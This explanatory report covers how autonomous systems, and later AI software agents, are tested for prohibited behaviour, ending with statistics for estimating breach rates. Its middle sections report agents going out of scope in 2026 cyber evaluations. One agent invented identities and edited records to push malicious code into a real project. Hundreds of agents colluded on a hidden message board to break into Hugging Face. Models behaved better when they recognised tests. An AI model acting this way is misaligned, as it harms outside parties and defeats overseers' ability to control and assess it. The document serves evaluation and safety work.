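In the invented fleet, the detector might miss a standing loader ten times in a row. If each miss has a probability of 1 in 100 and the misses are independent, the probability of the sequence is 10⁻²⁰. Alternatively, the loader might crouch (2 in 100) just as a neighbour arrives (5 in 100), with a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. The search would report the second path because it is more likely.

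The result is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. Mud on the lens could cause all ten misses, and if 1 lens in 100 is muddy, the first path is ten times as likely as the second. The search may also keep returning slight variations of one failure without finding others. The probability of one path is only part of the system's failure rate, which includes every path to failure.

### Searching for the edge between success and failure

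Boundary search looks for small changes in conditions that cause large changes in behaviour. If one mission succeeds and an almost identical one fails, the difference between them is a clue to the cause of the failure, whereas testers learn little from a thousand missions that all succeed easily.

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, describes the search behind the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed for testing uncrewed underwater vehicles. The tool runs a batch of random scenarios, then proposes many new ones. For each proposal, it examines the most similar scenarios it has already run and calculates

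σᵍ × dᵛ

where σ measures how much their results differ and d is their average distance from the proposal. The exponents g and v set the balance between the two. A high σ suggests a nearby boundary and a high d means that the area is poorly explored. The tool runs the proposals with the highest values and repeats the process.

On an artificial problem with two inputs and known boundaries, this method covered 59% of the boundary region in 1,000 runs, while evenly spread runs covered 32%. With three inputs and 3,000 runs, its coverage fell to under 5%, still more than three times that of evenly spread runs. However, when results are only pass or fail and all the neighbouring runs passed, σ is zero, so the formula scores the proposal zero no matter how little of its area has been explored. The method could therefore easily miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by successes, like the one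 in the Kongsberg study.

Mullins also tested the method on a simulated underwater mission. The vehicle had to visit three areas in order, surface in a fourth during a set period to transmit data, and return to a recovery point without hitting obstacles or entering a no-go area. Its designers deliberately gave it imperfect decision-making so that it would fail in varied ways. The search varied 18 factors:

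| Factors varied | Number |
|---|---|
| Mission start time, which determined the tidal current | 1 |
| Start and length of the transmission period | 2 |
| Position of the transmission area | 2 |
| Position of the no-go area | 2 |
| Positions of three small obstacles | 6 |
| Positions of two long barriers | 4 |
| Order in which to visit the mission areas | 1 |

The researchers submitted a million runs chosen by the boundary search and a million spread evenly. After they removed impossible scenarios, such as an obstacle on top of the recovery point, 883,000 of the boundary-search runs and 850,000 of the evenly spread runs remained. They sorted the results by whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it obeyed the safety rules, which gave four outcomes and six kinds of boundary between them. The boundary search put 20% less of its effort into the most common boundary and at least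 50% more into each of the others. Its samples were also about 10% closer to the boundaries on average.

One pair of scenarios, in which barriers blocked the vehicle's path, exposed a conflict between two safety rules. In one scenario, a shorter transmission period made the vehicle give up and leave earlier, which saved enough fuel to finish the mission. On the way home, it got stuck between the barriers and the no-go area. The software allowed a vehicle with a critically low battery to ignore no-go areas, so it eventually went through the no-go area. Each rule is sensible alone, and reviewers could have approved both without imagining the situation in which one would override the other.

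The team tested its results on the water at the Navy's range in Keyport, Washington, in November 2017. It had time for only 24 runs, so it selected five pairs of scenarios from 120,000 simulated ones. Before the runs, it simulated 2,000 slightly altered versions of each selected scenario. Most of the selected scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the first search had indicated, and several were near boundaries that the search had missed.

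In the water, two pairs behaved almost exactly as they had in simulation, although bad weather limited one of them to a single trial. A third showed the expected behaviour but followed a different route afterwards. In the other two pairs, both missions fell on the same side of the boundary until the team adjusted the transmission period or the fuel level. Mullins reports that the team eventually saw all the behaviours it was looking for. The trials therefore confirmed that the behaviours were real, but the simulation had poorly predicted the conditions in which they would occur.

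### What simulators leave out

The tidal data in the Keyport simulation had almost no relationship to the real currents. The vehicle's simulated speed was also wrong, though Mullins contradicts himself on whether the real vehicle was faster or slower. These errors occurred even though the team had already measured the vehicle's drag, buoyancy and battery use in Chesapeake Bay.

Inaccurate values in a simulator are easier to deal with than missing physics. If testers doubt their value for friction, they can vary it. But if the simulator treats a parked vehicle as fixed to the ground, the vehicle will never roll down a slope, whatever values they try. For the invented fleet, that simplification would hide the leaking brake. Testers can look for such gaps by repeating a few simulated runs on a real vehicle, including some in which the simulator showed no failure, because it may have missed one.

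People are harder to simulate. Porter and colleagues point out that anyone with a validated model of human decisions would already have solved much of artificial intelligence, so real people have to control some of the simulated figures. A soldier in a headset could invent ways of loading a cargo vehicle that no programmer would think of. But because she would know that the vehicle can't crush her, she might stand where she never would in a real yard.

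Porter and colleagues suggest another approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate convincingly. They compare it to how doctors train, handling simple cases under supervision and saying what they would do in harder ones. The base could begin with human drivers in the cargo vehicles while the software records the commands it would have given. Testers would then see real loaders, mud and lunch breaks without the risk of letting the software drive. But they would not see how people react to the software's choices, because the loaders would be responding to the human driver.

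### Failure paths and the Cruise crash

In failure-path testing, testers deliberately cause a fault and watch what happens. The Department of Defense lists faults such as a lost network connection, exhausted memory and two processes competing for the same data. Testers check whether the system logs the fault, recovers, or falls back to a simpler way of working. Porter and colleagues also propose removing or degrading whole modules in simulation. There are very many possible paths, and some faults have no visible effect until long after a test ends.

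Testers also need to examine what a system does after its fallback begins. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so it drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a camera had captured her legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision.

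Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The manoeuvre was dangerous here because it depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where the person was, just after a collision had made both uncertain. Cruise's software did harm by moving the car when it should have stayed still, whereas the harm in Tempe came from Uber's software holding back emergency braking.

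Some search methods would probably have discarded this scenario because a human driver caused the first impact. Li and colleagues, for example, test only conditions in which other road users obey the rules. That limit makes sense for deciding whether an autopilot is to blame for a crash, but testers who want to know what else the system might do should begin some runs just after someone else's mistake. For the invented fleet, they could put a dummy under the chassis or trap the dummy's sleeve in the tailgate, then trigger each of the vehicle's fallback manoeuvres in turn.

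### Behaviour that needs more than one system

Emergent behaviour is not simply surprising behaviour. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a shortcut through a cornfield because it can't tell a road from a field. This would surprise its owner, but it follows from the car's own design and needs no interaction. Each of the four kinds in their division of emergent behaviour calls for a different response from testers:

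| Behaviour | Example from the invented fleet | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, desirable | Vehicles take turns at a narrow gate | Confirm that it works |
| Expected, undesirable | Queues at the dock block a footpath at noon | Check that the base's procedures limit the harm |
| Unexpected, desirable | Vehicles spread out in a way that shortens queues | Note it, but don't spend test time hunting for more |
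| Unexpected, undesirable | A vehicle makes room for another and backs into a loader | Search for it and make it less likely |

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems causing harm together. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

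In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Futures prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading. During the episode, more than 20,000 trades in shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The causes are still disputed. The exchange that ran the futures market denied that the selling program was mainly responsible, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the same market. But if the regulators' staff were right, the firm could have tested its program against recorded trades for months without finding the problem, because recorded trades don't respond to new sales. A cargo vehicle's tests have the same weakness if the simulated traffic around it follows fixed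 routes.

Porter and colleagues give several reasons for testing different systems together. One system's actions can put another in a situation absent from its training, and its odd response can disrupt a third. Testing systems two at a time would miss such chains. There are also fewer people to resolve mismatches between systems, as a truck driver does by waving a confused colleague through a gate. Finally, a new system can behave perfectly while making an old one misbehave, so testing only the new system isn't enough.

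The number of combinations grows quickly as systems are added: a base with 10 different automated systems has 45 pairs but 1,013 possible groups of two or more. Porter and colleagues propose ranking the links between systems by how likely they are, how much the mission depends on them and whether a person who can adapt stands between the systems. Testers would run many rough simulations of the most important groups, examine unusual results in more detailed simulations, and hold regular live exercises to check that the simulations were realistic. Every system would need automatic recording, because no human observer could follow every interaction in a live exercise. Even then, testers might see a harmful behaviour without being able to tell what caused it, and would have to recreate it under controlled conditions.

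### When to stop searching

A search can continue as long as someone pays for the computers. Haugen and colleagues stopped when they understood as much as they wanted to, and the underwater team stopped when it had used up its planned runs. Neither stopping rule measures how much remains undiscovered, and the underwater team found new boundaries as soon as it looked more closely around its chosen tests.

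A method that the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of unwanted behaviour. Testers divide the number of kinds they have seen exactly once by the number of runs. Suppose the invented fleet's testers simulate 10,000 randomly chosen stops and see 12 kinds of unwanted behaviour, four of them only once. The chance that the next stop will reveal a new kind is then about 4 in 10,000. At 50,000 stops a year, about 20 stops would involve behaviour that the testers had never seen.

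The estimate assumes that the simulated stops are a random sample of real ones. It doesn't work for a boundary search or a guided fuzzer, which are designed to find unusual conditions, so testers need a separate batch of random runs to calculate it. It also doesn't account for severity, so a flickering headlamp counts the same as a crushed soldier.

Another check is to have two teams search independently. If one finds 15 behaviours, the other finds 12 and nine appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 15 × 12 ÷ 9 = 20. The teams have found 18 between them, so about two remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy behaviours.

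Testers should agree on a stopping rule before the search begins, while nobody has a result to defend. The base might require two different methods to complete a set number of runs on the final software without revealing a new kind of harmful behaviour. The count would restart after a new kind of harmful behaviour or any change to the software, including a repair, but not after a minor variation of a known fault. If the money runs out while harmful behaviours are still turning up, the search is incomplete, but the base can narrow the operating domain, for example to daylight and one vehicle per dock, and search again.

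## Prohibited actions by AI agents that work through software

The invented cargo vehicle has only a few commands, such as drive, steer, brake and sound a warning, so testers can work through them one at a time. They can't do that with a language-model agent, which is a program built around a large language model (software that generates text). The model writes requests, and the program's tools carry them out by, for example, running code, opening web pages or sending email. The model receives each result and generates the next request until it completes the task or its budget runs out.

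Suppose the invented fleet's base puts such an agent in charge of dispatching and tells it to clear the day's backlog without changing the vehicles' safety settings. The agent could reorder the stops, as the base intends. It could also email the loaders in a sergeant's name to hurry them, or write a small program that marks late loads as delivered. No designer built either action as a function, so an analyst who starts from a list of commands won't find them there.

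Instructions in ordinary language leave gaps too. For example, "Leave the safety settings alone" doesn't make clear whether the agent may shorten the 30 seconds that a vehicle waits after the loading zone empties. Breaches are also harder to detect. A tracker can measure whether a vehicle moved, but a person or another model has to read the record to judge whether an email is deceptive.

The agent may also reach its goal by forbidden means. The invented fleet's planning software learned over many training runs that creeping forward saves time. A language-model agent, however, can find a forbidden shortcut within a single task, because it keeps trying other routes when one fails. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Since the Department of Defense's testing manual excludes generative AI, testers have to get methods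 and results from AI companies and government institutes.

### Authorised scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its operator permits for a task. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from cybersecurity tests, in which the agent's task is to break into systems on a test network. The same intrusion is forbidden outside that network.

Testers set the scope of a test partly in words and partly with barriers such as network controls, and the two don't always match. OpenAI (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In the prompt, AISI told agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. It also identified the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope. AISI meant the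 agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it gave them live internet access to download tools and did not explain in the prompt what they could and could not do there.

According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts an agent as cheating if it pursues its goal by doing something out of scope or expressly forbidden. An agent can therefore cheat without breaking a written rule. Every model AISI had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so at a rate of 12.6%. That figure counts attempts, so it should be higher than a count of completed attacks on the same tasks.

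A test must also give the agent a chance to break the rule. For the invented dispatch agent, testers could leave a dummy password for the safety settings in a file that the agent is likely to open, then add an order that no vehicle can deliver in time. Using the password would be a breach. If the agent never opens the file, the run should not count as a pass, just as a stop with nobody in the loading zone doesn't test the rule on moving. Testers would also run a version in which every order can arrive on time, to find out whether the agent breaks the rule only when an order would be late.

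### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In the July exercise, AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times in total. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Its totals imply this breakdown:

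| Model | Runs | Runs with a breach | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About 8% of all runs contained a breach, but the share was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no breaches, but this is weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. Counting actions instead of runs would also mislead, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

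That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had not instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one run with a breach, used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. A rate that treats the 122 runs as independent would therefore be unreliable, and the small numbers make it more so.

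AISI's general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring for this evaluation. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these changes and the remaining work.

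### The September simulation

AISI then designed a test based on the July incident, using a simulation cut off from the internet so that it could harm nobody. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the simulation before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. AISI was looking for a complete supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The model then proposed attacking a target outside the scope.

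GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of runs, so 29.2% could mean 7 attacks in 24 runs or 292 in 1,000. The smaller sample would leave much more doubt about the true rate.

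AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Even then, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so a missing instruction can't explain every breach.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes the model treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Those runs are hard to classify, because a human employee who got the same answer from a manager might also go ahead. Testers could learn more by sending a plain refusal in some runs and no reply in others.

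OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it claims that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Both findings could be true, because ordinary coding tasks may seldom give an agent reason to leave its scope, whereas AISI modelled its test on a known incident and removed the filters. A buyer who saw only one result would have a poor idea of how the model behaves.

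### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month as AISI's first incident, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

Each agent had permission to attack one assigned program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the instructions said any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a contractor for METR.

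The test's design had not allowed for agents that would not give up. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This figure may be lower because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag regardless of how the agent had obtained it. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

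OpenAI also had not planned for the agents to talk to each other. They shared access to an internal service for installing software, which they turned into a message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the risks that its network controls addressed, such as uncontrolled outbound traffic and prohibited destinations, but the list does not include messages between agents.

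About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. Since "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the attackers were at most about 3.5% of the agents launched. That percentage is a poor guide to future risk because the agents recruited one another. Of 533 agents already using the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Like the trading programs in the flash crash, each agent responded to what the others were doing, so testing one agent alone would have missed the result.

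The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the right flag, but they predicted in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The same reasoning shows that agents often noticed they were exceeding their assignment. One noted that its instructions did not cover real outside systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may contain errors. They had six days at OpenAI to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them.

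Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. An internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the outage did not grasp the messages' significance. Agents had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

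OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August, according to its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra.

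### Tests that reached real organisations by mistake

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security attributes the access to a configuration error that left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet.

OpenAI reported a similar case at Irregular, a security company that tests its models. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error gave them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. OpenAI thinks the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. The model followed its instructions as written, so it is mostly up to the testers to prevent this. They could use names that nobody else can own and check from inside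 the test environment that the internet is unreachable.

### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts an agent's behaviour in use only if the agent behaves the same way when tested. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction, before acting. In tests unlike the training situations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

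However, the models' reasoning often included statements that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test reduced covert actions, while reasoning that treated the situation as real increased them. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from this recognition.

Recognising tests can greatly lower an agent's measured breach rate. Suppose the invented dispatch agent recognises 60% of its tests and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks a rule in 10% of the rest. Testers would measure a breach rate of 4%, but the rate in service at the base would be 10%. Discarding every run in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test would correct the figure only if the agent always wrote down that it had recognised one.

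Cybersecurity exercises could also overstate the risk. An agent that treats its surroundings as a game may attack targets that it would leave alone if it recognized them as real, as the model at Irregular apparently did. AISI names recognition of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, it concludes only that it is "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. For the July runs on the live internet, AISI could not establish when the agent had recognized that its targets were real.

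### Faulty tests or faulty models

Some of these breaches may have more to do with the tests than with the models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said that in the July incident AISI itself "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. AISI accepts part of this criticism. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within its scope, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules.

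A test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident supports the same view. It measures how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, so an outside group should repeat both checks.

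The set-up can't fully explain this behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some July runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, although both had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. The models must differ in a way that affects this behaviour, unless Mythos 5 happened to get most of the faulty prompts.

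Testers could separate the two explanations by repeating an incident with one condition changed at a time. They might repair the impossible task, then state the rule on internet use, then switch the filters back on. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that independent investigators also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR estimated that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues did not attempt one because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the model's training.

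A faulty set-up only partly excuses an agent's misconduct when someone is deciding whether to field it, because offices also give people impossible deadlines, vague permissions and access they shouldn't have. If the hypothetical dispatch agent cancels another unit's orders because its instructions were unclear, the base still loses the deliveries and the act is still malfeasance. The base should test the agent with the safeguards it will have in service, and again without them to learn how much its good conduct depends on them.

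### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Staying in scope had thus become a condition of release as well as something to measure. If the condition is that a model "reliably" stays in scope, someone must still decide how many breaches in how many runs are too many.

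By December, AISI was testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI again ran the models without their safeguards, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

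AISI disabled internet access throughout these runs. Even so, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another configuration error, which gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended. The error makes the result weaker evidence that the models could break in from outside.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that public versions of the OpenAI models have guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested versions lacked. The December test measured whether the models could break into a network they had permission to attack, not whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra did. A more capable model can do more damage each time it leaves its scope, so GPT-6.2 Astra would have to leave its scope less often than GPT-6.1 Astra to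 keep the risk the same.

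## Estimating how likely a prohibited behaviour is

When a test finds no breaches, testers can still report the highest breach rate at which that result would not be surprising. The calculation takes one line, and the rate is usually higher than people expect.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an invented cargo vehicle breaks the loading rule with probability p at each stop. It keeps the rule at one stop with probability 1 − p, and at n stops in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean stops look for the value of p that would have given them only a 5% chance of such a run:

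(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this value the upper limit at 95% confidence. For more than a few dozen stops, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 600 clean stops, the limit is about 0.5% per stop. At 50,000 stops a year, the invented fleet could still commit about 250 breaches a year. To show that it commits fewer than one a year, the testers would need about 150,000 clean stops, which would take all 20 vehicles three years. If the tolerated rate were one breach in a million stops, they would need three million clean stops, which would take 60 years.

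The limit is not an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were at or above the limit, the test would have exposed a breach at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. By the same arithmetic, nine clean runs of an AI agent are compatible with a breach rate of up to 28%. Nine is about the average number of runs for the five models without a breach in AISI's July exercise.

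A fleet that only just meets its standard, with exactly one breach a year, has a 95% chance of failing such a test by breaching at least once in 150,000 stops. Even a fleet ten times better has a 26% chance of failing. After a single breach, the testers can still support the same claim, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 237,000 stops in total.

### What the calculation assumes

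Koopman and Wagner (2016) say in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that calculations of this kind require representative testing and faults that occur randomly and independently. They call the resulting test lengths optimistic.

Test trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the invented fleet's 600 test stops consist of ten stops a day by one vehicle over 60 days, and the fault is a smear on the camera lens that lasts until the evening wash, so that either all ten stops in a day go wrong or none do. The testers have then made only 60 independent trials. The limit becomes 4.9% of vehicle-days. Since the fleet works 5,000 vehicle-days a year, with ten breaches on each bad day, up to about 2,400 breaches a year would be compatible with the clean record.

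*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that runs are independent. In its model, the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed, and assessors state how confident they are that failures cluster or, less commonly, that one failure makes the next less likely. Testers can also reduce the dependence directly by spreading the stops over more vehicles, days and yards.

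Representative conditions matter because a clean record in one setting may not carry over to another. The Department of Defense warns that black-box software, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, has unknown performance in untested scenarios. If all 600 stops took place in a dry yard with a dummy that never crouches, the 0.5% limit applies only to those conditions.

The software must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests can support a reliability claim only for the version tested. An update can make a system worse, so each version needs some road testing of its own, even if earlier versions showed a trend of improvement. Developers who update their software every month may never finish a long test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a method for reusing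 older evidence, which uses operation before a change to predict reliability after it, given some prior confidence that the software has no faults.

Testers should also set the number of stops beforehand. A vehicle that breaches the rule once in 500 stops has a 30% chance of completing 600 stops without a breach. If the testers restart the count after every breach without repairing anything, the vehicle will eventually pass.

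### Dark, wet stops

Suppose the invented vehicles never break the loading rule at ordinary stops, but break it at 4% of stops that are dark and wet. Such stops make up 5% of the total, or 2,500 a year, so the fleet breaks the rule about 100 times a year.

A test of 600 representative stops would include only about 30 dark, wet ones. The chance of a breach at a randomly chosen stop is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, so the chance that the test misses the fault is 0.998⁶⁰⁰, or about 30%. If the testers instead make 100 stops, all of them dark and wet, the chance of missing it falls to 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%.

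Testers have to suspect that darkness and rain matter before they can test for them, so the search for failures comes before the estimate. Even 100 successful stops in darkness and rain would give no evidence about stopping on ice.

Concentrating on bad conditions distorts the overall rate, so testers have to correct for it afterwards. They estimate the breach rate separately in each condition, multiply it by the share of real stops made in that condition, and add up the results:

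overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each w is a share of the fleet's exposure and each p is a breach rate. Suppose the testers make 100 dark, wet stops and see four breaches, then make 500 ordinary stops and see none. The raw rate is 4 in 600, which would mean 333 breaches a year. The reweighted rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.2%, which gives the correct figure of 100 a year.

More of the uncertainty now comes from the ordinary stops. Even after 500 trials without a breach, their breach rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The fleet makes 47,500 of these stops a year, so that could mean about 285 breaches a year. A team that reports only the 100 would be hiding this uncertainty.

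The share of stops made in each condition also needs evidence, because the estimate doubles to 200 a year if dark, wet stops are 10% of the total. The base can work out these shares from its delivery logs and weather records if the fleet will work the same hours as the trucks it replaces. An annual average may also mislead whoever is on duty in December, when half the stops might be dark. The weekly breach rate would then be several times the average, although the annual total would still be right.

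### Simulating rare breaches

If a breach occurs once in 10,000 stops, a simulator that copies ordinary conditions will produce about one in 10,000 runs, which is too few to estimate the breach rate reliably. Rare-event simulation produces more breaches in the same number of runs, then corrects the estimate for the increase.

In importance sampling, testers make dangerous conditions more common than they really are and give each run a weight:

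weight = real probability of the run's conditions ÷ their probability in the simulation

The testers add up the weights of the runs that ended in a breach and divide by the total number of runs. Suppose a loader is crouching at 2% of stops, a neighbour arrives at 5%, and both happen at one stop in 1,000. The invented vehicle backs into the loader only when both happen, and then only a tenth of the time. The testers set both probabilities to 50% in the simulator. A quarter of 10,000 runs then have both conditions, and about 250 of them end in a breach. Each breach has a weight of (0.02 ÷ 0.5) × (0.05 ÷ 0.5) = 0.004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.004 ÷ 10,000, or one in 10,000. With 250 breaches, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about 12%.

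If a survey of the yard later shows that loaders crouch at 6% of stops, the testers can recalculate the weights without rerunning any tests, which triples the estimate.

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates when testers exaggerate the wrong conditions. If they make nearly every simulated loader crouch, they will hardly ever see a breach that involves a standing loader. Until such a breach occurs, the estimate will be too low, and the testers will not be able to tell this from the results. When one does occur, it will have an enormous weight.

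Splitting breaks one rare event into a series of less rare steps. Suppose an invented vehicle rolls down a slope only after its brake pressure has fallen below 80% and then below 60%. The testers simulate 1,000 stops, and pressure falls below 80% in ten of them. They save the state of the simulation at that moment in each of the ten, and start 1,000 new runs from those states with fresh random disturbances. Pressure falls below 60% in 50. They start another 1,000 runs from there, and the vehicle rolls in 20. The estimate is the product of the three fractions:

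10/1,000 × 50/1,000 × 20/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

Three thousand ordinary runs would have had about a 3% chance of showing even one such breach. The result is less precise than one might expect from 3,000 runs, because all the later runs descend from the same ten stops. The testers also need a measure of how close a run has come to a breach, such as the robustness margin. Splitting helps little when a vehicle gives no sign of trouble until its software misclassifies a person and the vehicle drives off.

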